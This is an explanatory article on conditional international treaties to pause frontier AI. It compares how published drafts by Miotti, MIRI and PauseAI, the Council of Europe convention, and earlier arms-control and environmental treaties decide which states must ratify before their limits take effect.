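# AI pauses and safety treaties that take effect only when rival states join

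## How a state can sign a treaty now and be bound later

A conditional AI treaty is an international agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in which the limits start only once a stated condition is met. Often the condition is that a rival accepts the same limit, so the United States would accept one when China does, and vice versa. Researchers, campaigners and some political and company leaders have proposed arrangements like this since 2023. However, few published drafts contain a strict clause about rivals, and some treaties called "conditional" depend instead on whether AI has become too dangerous.

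A state has reason to make its commitment depend on its rivals joining. If it stops training its largest models while others continue (a unilateral pause), it gives up income, military uses and perhaps its lead. It gains little safety, because an AI system that escapes human control in one country endangers people in all of them. A coordinated pause, in which the main developers stop together, avoids both problems, but either someone has to go first or everyone has to act at once.

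### What it costs to stop alone

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contains a model simple enough to work by hand. Two states each choose to pause or to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds and it keeps control of the result, it wins and the other loses. If it fails to keep control, both suffer a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, with the same risk of failure. Here, winning is worth +10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. These numbers are illustrative, but the post uses the same nine-to-one ratio in one of its examples.

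| State A | State B | Payoffs to A and B, 5% chance of catastrophe | Payoffs to A and B, 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pauses | Builds | −14, +5 | −26, −10 |
| Builds | Pauses | +5, −14 | −10, −26 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5, −4.5 | −18, −18 |

With a 5% chance of catastrophe, A does better by building, whether B pauses (+5 against 0) or builds (−4.5 against −14). The same is true for B, so both build and get −4.5, when they could have had 0 by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, A does better by pausing if B pauses and by building if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and a joint pause is stable once each side feels sure the other will pause. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. That threshold would be 1% if catastrophe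 were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equal in size.

In both columns A's worst result is to pause while B builds.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a different model but also finds that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is less than c. In every version of the model,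 a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives two thresholds for the harm a state would suffer from losing control of a superintelligence. Above the lower threshold, a state prefers to pause if its rival also pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and low technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas put the thresholds at roughly 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning safely. A conditional treaty has most to offer between those thresholds, where each state would pause only if the other did. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and so has little reason to join a treaty.

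All of this depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race must be a trust dilemma, because the decisive military advantage that would make superintelligence worth racing for would also make war and loss of control more likely. That is a fair point against people who expect the advantage but dismiss those risks. But the stability of a joint pause depends on what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, which the argument does not establish.

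### "I will if you will"

A promise can be worded so that the row A fears never occurs. *Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay et al., 2015) illustrates this with a game about climate policy. Ten players have $10 each and may pledge any part of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar a player puts in returns only 20 cents to that player. If each player pays their own pledge, a selfish player pledges nothing. If the referee instead collects the amount of the lowest pledge from everyone, a player can't lose by pledging $10, because the others will match whatever that player actually pays. A selfish player then pledges everything, and all ten finish with $20.

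Apply the rule to the two states. If A promises to pause only if B does, and B promises the same, the two middle rows of the table drop out. What remains is a joint pause or the race that would have happened anyway. A loses nothing by making the offer, and if B refuses, A simply carries on building. (With more states the arithmetic becomes harder, since an outsider can spoil a pause among members.)

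That game relies heavily on its referee, and states have none. In the 5% column, a state that has joined still gains by cheating (+5 against 0), so the condition gets both sides to join, but only inspection and penalties keep them from cheating. In the 20% column, cheating brings no gain, and A does not have to trust B completely. On those numbers, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B is really pausing is above about 44%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that a state needs less confidence as the gap between a joint pause and a joint race widens. They also doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they put more weight on verification.

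### From signature to entry into force

Existing treaty law lets states make commitments that bind them only once certain other states have joined. For example, an imaginary Geneva Compute Treaty bans the training of AI models above a certain size. Under its closing articles, it takes effect on the ninetieth day after thirty states, including the United States and China, have ratified it.

In March 2027 the negotiators adopt the text. This settles the wording but binds no state to the ban. Brazil signs in June. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), signing a treaty that is subject to ratification does not establish a state's consent to be bound. It shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

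Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. Brazil's legislature approves the treaty, and in February 2028 Brazil deposits a document stating its consent with the depositary, which keeps the treaty and is often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) explains that ratification counts from the date of deposit. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that did not sign in time can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

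In this example, Brazil has consented to the treaty, which makes it what lawyers call a contracting state, but the ban does not yet apply to it. A treaty does not automatically enter into force when a state consents; according to the UN Watercourses Convention's guide to *Article 36*, this may depend on whether enough other states have joined. By the end of 2028, thirty-four states have ratified, including the United States, but the treaty is still not in force because China has not. China deposits its ratification on 1 March 2030, and the treaty enters into force for all thirty-five states on 30 May. In practice, such delays run from thirty days to twelve months, according to the United Nations handbook, and give governments time to pass the necessary laws. The drafters could also have chosen a later date for the ban's activation, which is when its limits start to apply.

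### A clause in the treaty, or a condition on one's own ratification

In the Geneva example, the condition that China join is part of the treaty itself, so it delays the treaty for every member. The United Nations handbook notes that some environmental and disarmament treaties also require particular categories of states to join before the treaty takes effect, so that the most crucial states take part from the outset. According to the handbook, this requirement normally delays entry into force.

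A state can also attach the condition to its own ratification. Governments did this with the Washington Hours Convention of 1919, an agreement on working hours in industry. Fourteen countries had ratified it by November 1929, but five of those ratifications were conditional on other countries and had not yet taken effect, according to a government statement in Hansard (1929), the record of British parliamentary debates. Hansard (1938) lists France's ratification as taking effect only when Germany and Great Britain had also ratified. Italy's required ratification by those two and by Belgium, France and Switzerland. The 1938 list also shows eighteen unconditional ratifications, but Britain and Germany do not appear as having ratified with or without conditions, so France's condition was still unmet nineteen years after the convention was adopted.

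Under this second method, states that ratify unconditionally go ahead while a state that ratifies conditionally waits. The condition needs careful wording when two states each wait for the other. If each requires only that the other has deposited its ratification, both ratifications take effect once both are deposited, but if each requires the other's ratification to have taken effect first, neither can take effect.

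A state can also use its condition to bargain for something other than the rival joining the same treaty. The Russian parliament approved START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty with the United States, in April 2000, but the ratification law barred the treaty from taking effect until the United States approved several 1997 agreements on a separate treaty limiting missile defences. The Senate had not debated those agreements when the Congressional Research Service wrote *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*.

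### Participation conditions and risk conditions

A participation condition makes a treaty's limits bind only once certain states, or enough states, have joined. It may name the states or set a threshold, such as a share of world GDP, that members must together reach. A risk condition makes the limits apply only once AI is judged too dangerous. The two conditions are independent, as variants of the Geneva treaty show.

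| Variant | When the training ban starts |
|---|---|
| Participation condition only | When thirty states, including the United States and China, have ratified |
| Risk condition only | When inspectors find frontier AI too dangerous, whether or not rivals have joined |
| Both | When the United States and China have ratified and inspectors have made that finding |
| Neither | For each state, on the day it ratifies |

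The arrangement in the last row is rare in its pure form, because most multilateral treaties need a minimum number of members to take effect. That number can be as low as two, as in a 1956 convention against slavery, and such a low threshold gives a state no assurance that its rival will join.

Only a participation condition deals with the fear of stopping alone. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. By itself, this risk condition could oblige a member to stop while a non-member carried on. Requiring both conditions closes that gap, but the treaty would never start if either one went unmet.

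Some proposals reverse the risk condition. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. The limits apply from the start and the developer must prove safety to lift them, whereas under a risk condition in the strict sense, training continues until somebody shows danger.

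### Training compute

States that make a common promise need a common unit to measure it. MacKay and colleagues write that the negotiators of the Kyoto climate protocol considered at least ten formulas for national emission cuts and could not agree on one. Most draft AI agreements measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies.

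In their review, Scholefield and colleagues give two reasons for choosing compute. First, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk, so compute works as an initial filter. Second, compute is physical. Large training runs need specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than they can assess the quality of training data or the design of an algorithm.

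There is no agreed threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements generally use lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so some researchers want the threshold reviewed every couple of months. A treaty may wait years for its last ratification, and a threshold that was strict at signature could be lax by the time it binds anyone. Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's ability, because developers can improve a model after its main training run or let it compute for longer when it answers.

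### The letter of March 2023

The public argument over pausing AI began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and laboratories were to spend it writing shared safety protocols with outside experts. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. They also called for new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

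The phrase "all key actors" in the Future of Life Institute's open letter is a rudimentary participation condition, but the letter did not name the actors or say what the willing should do if one of them refused. Within days, the institute responded to the objection that other countries would catch up during a pause. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it argued that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. It also suggested using training compute to define "more powerful than GPT-4".

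The first of those replies works only for a short pause. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until developers know how to build such systems safely. It urges the United States to act at once, but concedes that countries will not risk their competitive position for long if others do not stop, so it asks for a global treaty. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute itself moved to an open-ended demand, calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues recount, the think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

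## What published AI treaty drafts say about joining and taking effect

The 2023 open letter did not name its "key actors". Treaty drafts published since then are exact about what they would ban, often down to the number of arithmetic operations, but much vaguer about which states must join before the ban starts. None of the texts in the table below would delay its limits until both the United States and China have ratified, although one organisation's drafts come close.

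An early full draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has fourteen articles, including rules on ratification. It was written by Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture. The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a revised text with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). PauseAI's proposal is a list of demands, not a legal text. The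 last row of the table covers a real treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which does not try to slow AI down but shows how governments handled the closing articles on joining and taking effect.

| Text | Date | What it limits | Compute threshold | Who must join | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | Building, holding or using large models; any human-level AI or superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | Any two states | 60 days after the second ratification |
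| PauseAI | October 2024 | Training general models more powerful than GPT-4, unless their safety can be guaranteed | 10²⁵ FLOP, with two alternative tests | All UN members | No rule; individual countries should act at once |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* (MIRI) | 2025 | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chips | Ban above 10²⁴, reporting above 10²² | No state named | No rule |
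| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Much the same | Ban above 10²⁴, approval needed above 10²² | The United States and China, but only according to the commentary | No rule |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | AI that threatens human rights, democracy or the rule of law | None | Five signatories, including three Council of Europe members | Three months after the fifth ratification, on the first of the next month |

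Two related documents are policy outlines that no government could ratify as written. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC, 2023) is a blueprint that Miotti lists among the models for the fourteen articles. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, is a phased plan whose first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

Three of the rows give the figure 10²⁴, but they don't all count operations the same way. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on a literal reading those operations might not count at all. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

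### A treaty that any two states can start

Article II of Miotti's draft treaty requires each member to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether civilian or military. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how little compute they need. Under Article XIII, the treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification. For a state that joins later, it takes effect 30 days after that state deposits its ratification.

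Suppose that Norway ratifies in March 2028 and Kenya on 10 June. The treaty then binds both from 9 August. The ban on development would change little, because neither country trains frontier models, but the ban on use would change a great deal. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the limit of 10²⁴, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. Both countries would have to stop using these models. They would bear much of the burden of a pause and gain almost no safety, because American and Chinese companies would still be training the models' successors.

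Under Miotti's text, the United States would be bound 30 days after ratifying, whether or not China joined. In the two-state game, each side most fears being bound while the other is not, and nothing in the text prevents this.

The two-ratification rule works as a promise between rivals only if the United States and China ratify before any other state. Whichever ratifies first is then not bound until the other joins. But if a third state such as Norway has already ratified, a US ratification would be the second, and the treaty would bind the United States 60 days later even if China had not joined. The United States could protect itself by attaching a condition to its own ratification, as France did with the Washington Hours Convention. Miotti's closing articles neither forbid nor provide for such a condition.

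Even with the right two members, the ban would start before anyone could check compliance. Members report their own large concentrations of chips and agree to negotiate "in good faith" over independent inspections and an international agency to verify the rest. Those negotiations could take years, and in the meantime each side would have to trust the other's declarations. States that stay out lose nothing, because the treaty doesn't restrict selling them chips.

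A low number still has advantages. With two members, the treaty's annual conferences, hotline between leaders and talks on an agency could begin, and other governments would have something to join. Miotti offers the text as a template, not a finished agreement. Two members may be enough to get an institution going, but whether the treaty could stop the largest training runs depends on which two states join.

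### Every country, starting now

PauseAI wants all 193 UN member states to sign the treaty. This is probably not meant as a condition for the treaty to take effect, because PauseAI says in the same document that it wants the United States, or even California alone, to pause without waiting for anyone else. If it were a condition, any one state could block the pause by refusing to sign.

PauseAI calls for an immediate unilateral pause by the United States, followed by a universal treaty. The proposal has no rule linking the two, so it does not specify how long the United States should maintain its pause while other governments decide. It also does not require ratification, so all 193 governments could sign and, like Brazil in the Geneva example, still not be obliged to stop anything.

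PauseAI's proposal defines more carefully which models are too powerful. The limit covers a model if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. The last test would catch a small, efficient model that stays below a compute threshold. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they rely on compute instead. PauseAI also wants to require an international agency's approval for training models above a much smaller size, such as a billion parameters, and for releasing models.

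### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's drafts share most of their limits. They ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the drafts let people keep using existing models. Members also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

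The two drafts differ on who runs the system. In the *Tentative Draft*, all members meet in a conference with one vote each, and an executive council of fifteen decides most matters by majority. Five council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. The November 2025 draft has a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the text as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, with a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" limited to those two.

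The change makes joining more attractive to the United States and China and less attractive to other countries. A British or Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present. Under the earlier draft, a training run counted as approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. Amendments now take effect when the United States and China agree on them, whereas before, any member could block one. In exchange, the other members pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the council members fund.

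The vetoes also make it harder for the United States and China to check on each other. Either could block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory because these inspections need consensus in the council. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services. The agreement commits both countries to running independent verification efforts, and its technical staff must share everything they learn with both.

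### A treaty with no starting date

Neither the fifteen articles of MIRI's full text nor the web version specifies when the agreement enters into force, even though several provisions depend on that date. Members have 120 days from entry into force to gather their chip clusters into declared facilities, and the first review conference comes three years after the agreement takes effect. The definition of further training also depends on the date, since the stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP covers any model created before then.

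The lack of a rule on entry into force looks unintentional. The *Tentative Draft* says at the start of its annotations that its writers are not well versed in international law, and both drafts leave much of the detail to annexes. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty without such a rule enters into force once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise. The omission would therefore create a strict participation condition. If the United States and China alone negotiated MIRI's agreement, both would have to consent before it took effect, and if forty governments negotiated it, any one of them could hold it up.

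In their notes on the article that sets up the council, Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were party to it. Without China, the council would lack one of its two members, and there would be no Chinese inspector to give the signature that every medium-sized training run requires. However, the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't depend on the council or the inspectors. If the agreement somehow entered into force for the United States alone, that ban would apply to American companies in full. Commentary like this can help lawyers interpret a treaty, but a government that fears being bound alone would want the articles themselves to require both countries to join before the treaty takes effect.

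A late start would also loosen the compute threshold, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for four years between drafting and entry into force, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that had needed about 8 × 10²⁵ at the outset. MIRI's drafts let the agency's director-general tighten the limit immediately, for up to thirty days, before the council has to confirm the change. Miotti provides for a review every year. But neither mechanism exists until the treaty is in force. (Negotiators could of course change the number before signing.)

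### How the agreement treats states that stay out

MIRI's drafts differ most from Miotti's in how they treat non-members. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI allows AI chip sales between members by default, but by default refuses sales to non-members of AI chips and the machines that make them. Members also need authorisation to sell non-members advanced chips that have no special use in AI.

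Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reason to join, since member countries can keep their chips and buy more, under supervision. The threat of cutting off non-members has some force because chip production depends heavily on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A country cut off from all three would struggle to build a frontier data centre. It could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut this off too.

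Denying chips to non-members works poorly against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The United States is home to Nvidia, and China has an emerging chip industry, so neither would be entirely without chips outside the agreement. If China refused to join, the denial clause would be much like existing American export controls. The threat of losing chips can bring in other states, but the United States and China would need other reasons to join.

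Taiwan makes most of the AI chips, but its disputed status makes formal membership difficult, especially in an agreement that China co-leads. Scher and colleagues point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared that it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, so Taiwan might never formally join, even though the chip rules need its cooperation most.

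### Whether everyone has to join

Scher and colleagues think a pause must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nothing was enforced elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They base these estimates on the gap between existing models, and add that nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence.

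They argue that a treaty could be enforced everywhere without every country agreeing to it. The two leaders, the United States and China, could together draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to computing power, and could impose sanctions on the reluctant. If a holdout kept trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. They expect that a coalition led by a deeply worried United States and China would either bring other developers inside or suppress their work until it posed no threat.

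The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives this some support. The treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so even one such failure would be too many, and they rely on coercion when states do not consent.

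The same history shows how hard coercion is. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and an air strike on a nuclear-armed holdout could start the kind of war that the agreement is meant to prevent. By their calculation, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours, so members would have to act against a suspicious facility before it broke the limit, relying on intelligence about its owners' intentions. The agreement invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify such action, and members promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes. Non-members have made no such promise, and Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack, but a training run is not an armed attack.

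The argument is strongest for a country that imports its chips and depends on trade with the two leaders, as most countries do, and much weaker for a large nuclear power that already has chips stockpiled. It also requires both leaders to be alarmed enough to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither was in mid-2025.

In its May 2026 summary, MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and outlines a route that does not require it all at once. The two governments would first renounce AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test the inspections together before signing an agreement that other states could join. Scher and colleagues call their fuller version a hypothetical scenario,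 not a recommendation. Even so, this sequence would serve part of the purpose of the missing clause, because neither country would accept the ban before it had seen the other's inspectors at work. Miotti's treaty would impose the ban first and establish the means of checking it later.

### A real treaty with a low threshold

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its AI convention in 2024. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, covering systems from design to decommissioning to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on training compute, so joining does little to weaken a government's position in the AI race.

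Its entry-into-force rule is correspondingly relaxed. According to *The EU, UK and US sign international treaty addressing risks of AI*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, five signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the last necessary ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May. This is a limited participation condition, based on number and region, that does not require any particular state to join.

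The convention has struggled to meet even this modest threshold. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and by late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and it had no date for entry into force. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the convention still needed all three of the required member-state ratifications, plus one more from any signatory. Fifteen signatories, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, could provide the member-state ratifications.

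A low threshold keeps any one state from blocking a treaty, but ordinary delays in parliaments and ministries can still make it slow to take effect. Two years after signing, most of the governments that had accepted the text had not ratified it, though they had little to lose from it. A ban on frontier training would require far more of them.

The convention's rule for latecomers would suit a frontier AI treaty even less. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may invite a non-member state that took no part in the negotiations to join, but only if every existing party consents, according to a 2024 article in a University of North Carolina law journal, also titled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. This rule protects shared standards in a human-rights treaty, but in a pause it would let one small member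 keep out the rival whose participation the others were waiting for. Miotti leaves accession open, which suits a pause better.

### Which drafts wait for rivals

The articles of Miotti's treaty would allow it to take effect before rival states join, and PauseAI's call for countries to act at once does not depend on rivals joining either. The Council of Europe's convention takes effect after five ratifications, none of which has to come from a leading AI developer. MIRI's agreement is the only one built around the participation of both the United States and China, and it would probably require both to join before taking effect if they were the only negotiators. But that requirement comes from a default rule of treaty law and the drafters' commentary, and it would be different with a different set of negotiators.

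Other proposals explicitly state different conditions. The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on a finding of danger. Some plans for middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead frontier AI) depend on members reaching 20 percent of a world total.

A short change would fix either full text. Miotti's Article XIII could have the treaty take effect once the United States and China have both ratified it, instead of at the second ratification, and MIRI could add a sixteenth article with the same rule. Each government could then ratify without fear of being bound alone, but either could also keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

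## How earlier treaties set which states must join first

Negotiators of earlier treaties also had to choose between giving each essential state a veto and risking that the treaty would start without them. Most treaties use one of three rules. Some list the states that must ratify (a named-state condition), others require members to make up a set share of some total (a share condition), and the rest require only a certain number of ratifications. The table also includes START II, where Russia attached a condition to its own ratification.

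| Treaty | Opened for signature | What had to happen first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | September 1996 | 44 listed states ratify | Not in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | July 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others ratify | In force March 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | September 1987 | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force January 1989 |
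| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | March 1998 | 55 ratifications covering 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force February 2005, without the United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | September 2017 | Any 50 states ratify | In force January 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |
| START II | January 1993 | Both sides ratify, and the United States approves further agreements | Never in force |

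### Listing states by name

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear test explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the 44 are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list covered every country likely to be able to build a bomb, but it also included states that did not want the treaty. India objected to making entry into force depend on Indian ratification, and refused to sign. According to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, the Geneva talks ended without consensus in August 1996. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote.

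The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), an announcement by the treaty's own organisation, reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. But only 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified, according to a 2025 conference declaration on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The other 144 ratifications, including Tonga's, don't count toward entry into force.

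Nine of the states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect have not done so. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, reports that North Korea, India and Pakistan have never signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, 51 to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Some of the other states also tie their decision to what the United States does, according to the center.

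The states that have ratified can do little about the delay. *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), explains that a majority of them could call a conference on it once the treaty had been open for signature for three years. Such a conference can urge the missing states to ratify, but it cannot remove them from the list. Signatories have largely refrained from testing anyway, and IPPNW considers all of them compliant. But Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

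The NPT had a much shorter list, naming only the three depositaries (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and requiring any 40 other signatories to join them. All three wanted the treaty, and it entered into force twenty months after opening for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992, so the treaty might have taken another 22 years to enter into force if the clause had named them too.

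Naming the states that must join first works when those states already want the treaty. It assures each of them that the others will be bound too, but gives an unwilling state little reason to join.

### Requiring a share of the total

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption of those chemicals (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011, *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*). It entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after it opened for signature.

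A share condition can give a state a veto without naming it. If members must hold two-thirds of the total, a state with more than one-third can block the treaty by staying out. Several smaller states can also block it together, or make up the share of one that refuses.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits most of Montreal's success to provisions other than the share condition. Members may not trade ozone-depleting substances, or products containing them, with non-members. Rich members also pay poorer members' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join, and because they did, members never had to use it.

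Kyoto's share condition let the treaty take effect without its largest emitter, but only after years of bargaining. The United States had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. When it refused to ratify, the remaining countries accounted for about 64%, nine points more than the treaty required. Russia, with about 17%, could then block the treaty alone, and Japan and Canada, with about 12% between them, could block it together.

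According to Barrett, Japan and Canada demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils as a condition of ratifying. He attributes this to a worry that industry would move to countries without emissions limits. The 55% rule gave them more bargaining power. Russia had already received an emissions allowance well above what it was likely to need. Its limit was its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were almost 29% below that. Russia ratified in November 2004, and Kyoto took effect the following February. A 65% threshold would have given the United States a veto as well and, judging by the US record since, the treaty would never have taken effect.

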